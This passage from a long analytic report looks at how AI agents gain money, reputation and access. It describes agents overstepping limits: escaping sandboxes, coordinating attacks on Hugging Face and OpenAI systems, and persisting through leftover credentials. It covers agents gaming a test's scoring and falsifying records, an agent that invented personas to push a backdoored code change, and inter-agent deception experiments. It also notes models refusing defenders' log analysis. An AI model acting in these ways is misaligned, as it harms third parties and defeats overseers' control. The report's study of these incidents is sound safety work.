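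As with money, the reputation may not belong to the agent. Ratings normally belong to an account, and the company behind the account can replace the model and keep the ratings. The company's position can then outlast the capability that earned it. A good record could keep bringing in customers after a cheaper, weaker model takes over the work, or it could bring a better model customers immediately.

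Reputation is also easier to fake than a bank balance. One party can register many agents and have them vouch for each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. If ratings are easy to fake, agents that are good at deception may win more business than agents that are good at the job. Customers who realise this will stop relying on ratings, and honest agents will lose the benefit of theirs.

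How much reputation concentrates wealth depends heavily on the marketplace. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulated a labour market of AI agents and found that the weight given to reputation, limits on how much work an agent can take on and rules that spread jobs among more agents all materially affected wages and the concentration of wealth. The simulation left out the cost of computing and the manipulation of ratings, so it can't show how strong the loop would be in practice. A platform that keeps the ratings can counter this concentration by capping them, letting old ones expire or sending some customers to newcomers. Reid and colleagues consider such corrections easier to make for reputation scores than for market prices, which no single party sets.

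## Persuasion as a route to money, cooperation and authority

An agent that persuades people may get money or access without having to offer anything in return, which a trade would require. A single act, such as a donation of one pound, helps the agent only once. Continuing cooperation is worth more, because the person keeps helping as new requests come up. Authority is worth the most. An agent has authority when people accept that it may decide things for them, even if they have never spoken to it or think a particular decision is wrong.

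Single acts are the easiest to measure, because a researcher only has to arrange a conversation and see what the person does next. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

### AI models against expert persuaders

In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. Software randomly matched each participant with a human or an AI model, and the researchers did not reveal which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

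The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. There were also 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

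| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Survey workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models changed agreement by 13 or 14 points. Among participants who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. After eight hours with a coaching tool, the debaters improved by only one point, which could easily have been chance. The tool let them chat with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

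The models' advantage came mainly from how much they wrote. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under those limits, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

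Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in agreement better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, and their suspicions of lying had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of the persuader's writing was false. The link between the number of claims and persuasion is only a correlation, but the speed limit was a proper experiment. The experiment suggests that the models won by presenting more material in 15 minutes, without needing to read people better than a debater does.

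### Donations, and how long the effect lasted

In the fourth experiment, participants talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity in earlier years. Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

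This turns capability into money quickly and fairly reliably, though the money goes to the charity. It would be hard to build a feedback loop on it. The study paid participants about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of a listener's time cost about £2, roughly nine times what Claude raised. The £1 limit kept donations small, and a real appeal might raise more per person. But a real fundraiser has to find people who will chat with a stranger for ten minutes without pay. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Even a very persuasive agent still needs access to an audience, which is a form of position.

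In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals once more, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI models' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If the AI effect had shrunk at a constant rate, its monthly loss rate would have been:

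1 − (1.9 / 12.9)^(1/10) ≈ 17%

Two measurements can't show whether the decline was steady, and most of it may have happened in the first few days. When participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a measurable effect on how much they donated.

One conversation therefore produced a single act of giving but no lasting habit. Whether repeated conversations would do better is still an open question, and probably a more important one, because some people talk to the same chatbot every day. The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and a friend or a doctor might have done much better than the debaters.

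Gains from persuasion can also outlast the belief that produced them. If an agent persuades someone to set up a monthly payment or share a password, the payments continue until somebody cancels them and the password works until somebody changes it, even if that person is no longer convinced. An agent seeking access could therefore gain more from one careless approval than from months of goodwill.

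### A software maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get such an approval from a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had given seven models a difficult security exercise on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had open internet access, and AISI had turned off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks.

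AISI ran the exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The 19 actions are not independent, because most of them were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent submitted a harmful change to an open-source program. The change needed the maintainer's approval, and the agent invented several people to press for it. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the change and posted a warning. Two accounts replied, arguing in detail that he was wrong. Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly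 accusing someone". He checked his suspicion with Anthropic's own Claude chatbot and stood by the warning, and the maintainer rejected the change. GitHub, which hosts the program, later suspended the accounts.

According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent kept this up for 34 hours and got nothing from the maintainer. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert, but that alert came on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began.

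The maintainer was in a much better position to resist than the participants in the persuasion experiments. Those participants were alone with the persuader, had no particular reason to check what they read and lost little by agreeing. The maintainer had users to protect, had heard from a stranger who disagreed in public, and could inspect what the code did, which did not depend on how many arguments were made or how many accounts made them.

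One refusal is far too little evidence for estimating a success rate, though. AISI found no real-world harm but warned that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. Without Demir's warning, the maintainer might have approved the change. AISI's set-up also contributed to the agent's behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to complete by permitted means, and nobody had told it not to deceive people. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agent took the exercise to be fictional. Anthropic has called the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

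The agent invented people to fake the standing that a real engineer earns over years of good work. They existed for only a few days and failed to persuade the one person whose approval the agent needed. The agent had more success with other agents. It left behind accounts and instructions for using them, and later agents working on the same exercise found and used the accounts, so its position passed to them.

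### Agents as targets

As companies let agents approve requests and spend money, an agent may be able to get approval or money by influencing another agent instead of a person. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how easily one agent can influence another. They told the influencing agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without such instructions. Where one agent had to approve another's requests, instructions to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, instructions to persuade by 19 and instructions to coerce by 6.

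In another test, two agents negotiated a meeting time on behalf of different users. Without special instructions, the influencing agent got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs. With persuasion, it got that time in 36.3% of runs, but another 34.9% ended with no meeting, often because the persuader rejected a compromise the other agent had offered. Coercion had a similar problem. Deception worked best: the agent got its preferred time in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% ended with no meeting.

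The test that came closest to continuing cooperation had two agents work on a research problem with a shared forum and files. One of them had a hidden goal of steering the other towards an unproductive line of work. With this hidden goal, the share of runs in which the other agent changed direction rose by an average of 21 percentage points, and by more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was paired with a copy of itself. Some other models had almost no effect on their partners.

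The target agents handled threats well. When they rejected a request after a threat, they usually identified the coercion and explained that it had no bearing on their decision. They handled false statements much worse, as did the human participants who chatted with AI models. An agent that ignores threats may still approve a harmful request because of an invented fact that it cannot check.

These results show what agents can do when instructed, which may differ from what they would do unprompted. Agents told only to persuade often made false claims too, so the methods overlapped. Even so, an agent is an attractive target. The conversations in these tests lasted at most 16 turns, and no human had to read them. If many companies use the same model, an approach that works on one copy may work on the others, whereas each software maintainer is a different person. The gain would last until the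 target's owner noticed and withdrew the permission.

### Authority and intelligence

None of these experiments gave an agent authority over people, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has questioned whether intelligence does much to win it. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, May 2026) argues that a common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, is really a definition of power, because it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, then in Patel's view the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of it.

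In Patel's view, power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who wrote that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with outcomes among nations. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

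Comparing individuals proves less than it seems to, because intelligence could help a great deal in gaining power even though the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. A reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Reaching high office also takes charisma, ambition and a tolerance for risk, and the person with the best mix of these qualities is unlikely to be the most intelligent person in the country.

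The same reader argued that a single AI system is already a group, because it can copy itself and share what it remembers. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on Patel's essay made a similar point about thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals. Patel's comparison of nations supports their argument, since a group of copies might get the benefits he attributes to a clever society. Copies could also do the work of a large staff, so the system would depend less on human trust.

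But a group of copies that cooperates readily may also be easy to mislead from within. In the shared research test, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 most easily led another copy astray. Having more copies also doesn't make anyone outside the group accept its decisions. The invented people on GitHub were an attempt to make one agent look like several independent supporters, which can work only until somebody checks whether they exist.

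The forum commenter also argued that an AI trained on the right data could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Patel had already accepted that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, and objected only that training on tasks such as coding does not select for them. The persuasion experiments partly support the commenter, because general-purpose models beat champion debaters at changing people's minds. But they did so mainly by supplying a lot of information, and most of the effect was gone ten months later. Authority does not depend on the holder convincing everyone. People pay taxes to governments they voted against because they accept the office.

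Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". A firm needs very little authority to start doing this, because it can get customers and money by selling a good product cheaply to people who have no opinion about who should run things. The bargaining results in Project Deal suggest that better agents would help it do so. The firm's human owners would hold the gain at first, but the people and companies that came to depend on the firm would also have to consider what it wants.

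Patel's argument is therefore a good reason to expect some conversions to be slow. A system that wants a large public to accept its decisions has to build trust over years, and thinking faster does not make elections happen sooner. Lasting cooperation from people who can check what they hear and talk to each other probably takes years too. But the argument gives no reason to expect a donation, a sale or another agent's approval to be slow, and it does not apply to hacking, which does not require consent.

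An AI system can also gain authority more directly, when an official or a manager delegates part of theirs to it. This can be done in an afternoon. The system has to convince only that one person, or nobody if the person just wants to save money. They can take the authority back equally quickly, at least while the organisation still employs people who could do the work.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if both sides of a political contest rely on the same few models, the companies that develop them could influence the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. These companies would not have to persuade voters themselves, because the people using their models would already have an audience.

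## Hacking for access in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have published accounts of the incident, so readers can follow the agents' gains and losses almost hour by hour.

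The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software using one particular flaw. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. It had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI says it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

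### From the sandbox to administrator rights

The agents reached the internet through a server that OpenAI had provided for downloading software packages. In late June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run had gained administrator rights on this server. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 27 June and traced it to the test, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt server on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet through the new one.

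OpenAI gives these times for most of what followed:

| Time (UTC) | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 08:30 | They run commands on an outside computer that a customer rents from the cloud company Modal |
| 9 July, 18:14 | They find a leaked login for an account at another company |
| 10 July, 09:41 | They find 14 leaked Hugging Face user credentials |
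| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives them confidential data, including internal credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | They run their first command on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, early morning | They have administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
| 13 July, 00:50 | They download private source code |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about agents on its own systems |
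| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and starts removing their access |

The agents took three days and 16 hours to get from the internet to running their first command on Hugging Face's servers, then less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access. The speed of converting capability into position therefore depends a great deal on when one starts counting. A defender who notices an attack only when the attacker's first command runs on a server has already missed most of the time available to stop it.

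Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, or about 163 an hour. The pace was very uneven, and according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions fell on 11 July alone. That is one every 11 seconds. The true numbers are higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

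### What the agents reached and took

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents made limited use of four accounts on services outside Hugging Face. They used one account, at a company that OpenAI does not name, to store stolen credentials and attack files. They used the rented computer at Modal as their base for the attack. OpenAI found no sign that the unnamed company's systems had been harmed, and Modal confirmed that the agents had not broken into its platform.

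At Hugging Face itself, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for the website. They gained full control of at least one of the machines running those workers and administrator-level access to a connected group of servers. They copied four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's internal network, cloud services, code storage and messaging system, along with dozens of keys for outside services. One agent changed a private repository and proposed adding its change to the company's code, but nobody merged it.

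The agents used little of this access. They opened no customer content except five datasets whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they tampered with public models, datasets or software packages. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker with the same access and a different goal could have done much more harm, so the limited damage is poor evidence of how much position the agents had gained.

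### How the agents made one another more capable

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that week, each supposed to work alone. Some discovered they could leave notes for one another on the package server. Three hours after the first note on the main message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

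This turned position into capability. Each agent that found the board gained access to credentials, working tools and the results of hundreds of other agents, although its weights did not change during the test. For example, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a private dataset. Without the board, it would have had to break in first.

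The attack moved from agent to agent in much the same way. One agent found the leaked user credentials on 10 July, and early the next morning it found a first way to get confidential data out of Hugging Face. This produced internal credentials, which were on the board 26 minutes later. A second agent repeated the method and published its results, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. A third agent ran the first command on Hugging Face's servers that afternoon and then became one of the coordinators, who divided the work into separate areas and assigned agents to them.

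The agents needed little persuasion. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the other agents. Winning lasting cooperation from people, by contrast, takes weeks or years. The high participation rate supports the argument that a group of near-copies can act like a large staff, though OpenAI had trained most of these agents to collaborate, and copies of another model might have been less willing.

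Some agents gave up their own chance of completing a task by running experiments that were likely to break their environment, so that the other agents could learn from the result. Others looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budget and pressed them to volunteer. A lone agent can't do research this way, because its work ends the first time an experiment breaks its environment.

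METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. No single agent is known to have reached them, but METR had no comparison group of isolated agents and says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted. The agents often duplicated one another's work, and their attempts to coordinate sometimes broke down into conflict. They also used far more computing power than one agent would, so a fair test of how much sharing added would compare them with a single agent given the same total budget, or with 1,200 agents given that budget but not allowed to communicate.

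The investigation had other limits. The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the reading, and say they cannot rule out that it misled them. Agents had falsified small entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. I would trust the number of messages, which comes from the server's files, more than the explanations of what each agent was trying to do.

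The group could keep the access it had gained when individual agents stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. All 11 agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Activity fell by about half, from 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July. But the remaining agents could still use the stolen credentials, and almost a day later some of these agents entered Hugging Face's internal network and copied its source code.

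### What the access was for

METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test's automatic scoring program worked. Hugging Face's investigators had believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test.

Many of the agents' tasks could not be done, and agents given one of these looked for another way to get a passing score. ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the flaw the agent has to use. The agents worked out the answers within hours, but they assumed the scoring program would also check how an agent had found its answer. They thought other people's records of ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, might contain details of this check.

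The agents attacked a company for days to get past a check that OpenAI was not using. According to METR, they could have received a passing score on the first day by submitting the answers they already had.

The access also did not help the agents with the obstacle they imagined. By 13 July they had found no general way to pass the impossible tasks. One leading agent had hoped that Hugging Face's servers might also run the programs that ExploitGym asked agents to attack. It asked other agents to look for a connection, but they found none, and it then seems to have lost interest.

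An AI system can use its capability to gain a strong position and still fail to turn that position into more capability. The agents got administrator rights at a major company, but those rights were of little use for their tasks. How useful a position is depends on the goal. Cloud credentials and keys to outside services would have been very useful to an agent looking for computing power, or to criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it.

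METR's account also makes it hard to treat the attack as a search for power in general. Tarsney's results concern agents that choose between situations by how many options each one gives them. The agents in this attack had an ordinary, narrow goal, which was a test score. They still accumulated position in pursuing it, gathering credentials they had no immediate use for, but the work slowed when results for the test failed to appear.

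### Detection, removal and what was left

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it used language models to sort through its security alerts. To reconstruct the attack, its staff first sent the logs to leading commercial models, which refused to process them because their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company then analyzed the logs on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The defenders' effective capability also depended on access, and for a short time they had less access than the attackers, whose filters OpenAI had turned off.

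Most of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. It also revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. On 13 July, the remaining agents noticed that their keys no longer worked. One of them concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

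OpenAI took another week to find out that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The discovery began with an alert on 19 July that agents were now breaking into OpenAI's research systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they might be looking at the same incident.

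The agents that triggered this alert ran on a different unreleased model. They found material left by earlier agents in a part of the package server that anyone on the network could read, including what they needed to create new administrator credentials. They used these credentials to regain the administrator rights that the earlier agents had obtained, then read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. A model that had no part in gaining this position could take it over days later, just as AISI's agents had found and used accounts left by earlier ones.

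Leftover material of this kind makes removal harder, because deleting an agent's account achieves little if the next agent can make another. On 20 July OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI also started to rebuild the affected systems from scratch. By 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model and of models derived from it.

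No public account suggests that the agents still held any working access after that. Some of what they took can't be taken back, though, because copies of source code stay readable even after stolen keys are revoked. The agents had moved files through public web pages, and HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 files they left there.

Wiping the server removed the agents' position, but the research model may have kept a habit of rebuilding it, learned in training. OpenAI notes that it trained this model during the weeks when agents could already reach a message board and the internet through the package server. The rebuild on 6 July erased the board, and two days later agents running on this model had set up a new one by a different method. Training may have taught the model that looking for other agents is useful. But the model might have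 tried this anyway, since the agent that started the main board appears to have worked out the idea on its own while stuck on an impossible task.

### California's lawsuit and other breaches

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the large AI developers have found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

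The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stopped it. The response was much faster than in July, but at the pace of 11 July, agents would still carry out about 640 actions in two hours.

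California's lawsuit could make OpenAI liable for access to Hugging Face that its agents gained, though the company did not ask for that access and apparently did not use it. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Schneier had asked in August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion. One of his readers replied that prosecutors would have trouble proving intent because the company's conduct looked more like recklessness.

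NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have found that their AI systems hacked into places where they should not have been. Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

### How often hacking succeeds

These cases do not show how often hacking by AI agents succeeds, because reports of incidents rarely include the number of attempts. An agent that tries a stolen password and fails seldom makes the news. OpenAI's report mentions a variety of unsuccessful attacks by its agents but does not count them.

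Incident counts also depend on who looks for incidents and what they publish. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control when California sued, about a third of the 80 it had reported to the state. IBTimes UK points out that those 80 were not necessarily all successful attacks, since an agent can leave its sandbox without breaking into anything. A rise in reported cases might come from more capable agents, more testing or better monitoring.

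Even the unusually detailed records of the Hugging Face incident don't give a usable success rate. Most of the 700 agents used access that a few had found, so counting 700 separate successes would be wrong. The incident could instead count as one success in one attempt, but that is almost no help in predicting the outcome of the next attempt.

Controlled trials are more informative. AISI has tested models on a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. The attack succeeded in 3 of 10 runs at first and in 6 of 10 in a later round. The 95% intervals are roughly 7% to 65% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second. If nothing had improved, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The trials show that an agent can sometimes complete a long attack, but ten runs per round are too few to measure any improvement well.

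They also show how sensitive a long attack is to small errors. Suppose that every step has the same chance s of success, that the steps are independent and that a failed step ends the attack. Then:

chance of completing the attack = s³²

A 30% success rate for the whole attack implies that the per-step success rate s is about 96.3%, and a 60% rate implies that s is about 98.4%. Under these assumptions, doubling the success rate of the whole attack requires s to rise by only about two percentage points. The formula is a simplification because real agents can retry failed steps. But it explains why agents may go from almost never finishing a long attack to finishing it often without a dramatic change in skill.

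Another AISI test measured whether agents would start a simulated supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people then install. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested before its release and without its cyber filters, completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend on both how often an agent tries and how often it succeeds when it tries, so Astra could be more skilled than Sol, more willing to go beyond its instructions, or both.

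Rates like these matter more when somebody runs many agents. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Two runs at Astra's rate, or 11 at Sol's, give about an even chance of at least one successful attack. Even 11 is a tiny number for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents in a week. Real runs are not independent, because agents with the same weights tend to fail at the same point. But when agents can communicate, one agent's success can quickly spread to all the others, as it did on 11 July.

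Both tests measure whether an agent gets in. Conversion reliability also requires the access to last long enough to be useful, which depends on the goal and on how quickly the owner reacts. The agents in the Hugging Face incident kept their access for about two and a half days after first obtaining the company's internal credentials. That was long enough to copy the company's source code but would have been far too short to run a business on its servers.

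## Stolen and purchased computing power, and agents that copy themselves

An attack agent needs a model to run on, and criminals have been using stolen accounts to make other people pay for it. The security company Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in May 2024 (LLM stands for large language model). If the model then helps to steal the next account, the thief turns capability into position and position back into capability without needing customers or training a new model. This is the shortest loop of this kind that criminals are known to have attempted.

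The early thefts did not form a loop. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes how researchers at the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked one of their own Amazon cloud keys and recorded how it was used. Within minutes, somebody was using it to run a sex-chat service. Over two days, the service sent more than 75,000 successful requests to AI models, while its subscribers paid the person who ran it. The models served those subscribers but did nothing to obtain another key.

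### An attack agent that runs on its victims' models

In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. An attack tool connected to it and sent its complete instructions, because it had no model of its own and relied on the decoy for planning. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The model was to look for vulnerable systems, steal passwords and databases, and install software that mines cryptocurrency.

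The tool could also search for more leaked keys and unprotected models. Symantec concluded that the tool's designers meant it to sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next" (quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*).

People wrote the instructions, supplied about 74 software tools and added a long passage meant to make commercial models ignore their safety training. They would also have received the cryptocurrency. The victims would have paid for everything else. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that using a stranger's account also hides the attackers' identity and keeps them from being banned.

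Symantec captured the design of a loop but did not see it run, because its decoy carried out none of the instructions. TechRadar points out that the company did not say how many victims or attackers there were. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, and most of the requests came from people or programs looking for exposed models or testing stolen keys. This suggests that many attackers want free access to models, but it does not show how often they get it.

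An agent of this kind is easy to copy because it consists of instructions and ordinary software and uses whatever model it finds, so it doesn't have to move a large file of weights between machines. But it depends on models that other people control, and a company that sells access to a model can block the account the agent uses. An agent that carries its own weights keeps working until somebody finds the machine it runs on.

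### What stolen access is worth

Google's security researchers follow the underground market for AI accounts, and Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* in September 2026. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the numbers of buyers and sellers both grew during 2026 and that the average advertised price of an account more than doubled. Demand probably grew faster than supply, since prices rose even though there were more sellers. But these are asking prices, and Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* reports that the legitimate price of AI has also risen.

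Stolen access is still very cheap. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that Google found discounts of up to 97%. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise to replace the account for free if the AI company blocks it, so the seller bears the loss.

The low price also limits what a thief can earn by reselling access. Someone who steals $1,000 worth of model use and sells it at a 97% discount gets $30. A thief who can use the model profitably, such as by breaking into more companies, therefore has a good reason to keep the access.

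One attacker in Google's data came close to doing this. After entering an organisation's cloud, the attacker used it to run a group of AI agents that collected login details from other victims. Biometric Update reports that planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours and yielded thousands of credentials. A person chose the goal and wrote or supplied the agents' instructions, while the agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed technical problems by themselves. The attacker, who seems to have wanted money, held the stolen credentials. It is not publicly known whether any of them were used to fund more agents.

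Another intruder took computing power, data and tools at once. According to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026), this person used a developer's leaked token to enter an organisation's cloud and switched on a Google AI service there. The intruder then built a system to search the organisation's data, and applied for more graphics processors in the organisation's name. The organisation paid for all of it. The intruder would lose most of this once the organisation closed the account.

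### How METR lost $600,000 in credits

METR (2026) describes a theft from METR itself. In March 2026, one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that AI had largely written. A software fault silently disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for the key it used to access its model, and got it. The attacker then used the key for about three weeks, consuming around $600,000 worth of credits.

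That comes to roughly $29,000 a day, and nobody noticed at first. METR often runs very large tests and was used to strange error messages from AI companies. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR saw no growing bill, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

METR suspects that the attacker searched newly registered websites for exposed keys. It doesn't say what the attacker ran on the stolen credits or whether they sold the access. At a 97% discount, $600,000 in credits would sell for only $18,000. Either way, the gain went to people, and there is no sign that any model used the credits to obtain more access.

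In May, METR received a tip that hackers, apparently seeking money, were targeting it and might want access to leading models. The hackers relied heavily on agents to search for weaknesses, but METR found no evidence that they reached any non-public data. The successful theft, by contrast, required only a poorly secured login page and a question to an agent. Okta mentions two more thefts of model access, one that cost an organisation nearly $1 million and one that left a software architect with a $25,000 bill.

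### An agent sent to find better models

In late October 2026, somebody used an attack agent to try to gain access to two of the newest AI models by stealing credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to models from several companies. One target was the AI company Perplexity, which published an account of the attack on 2 December.

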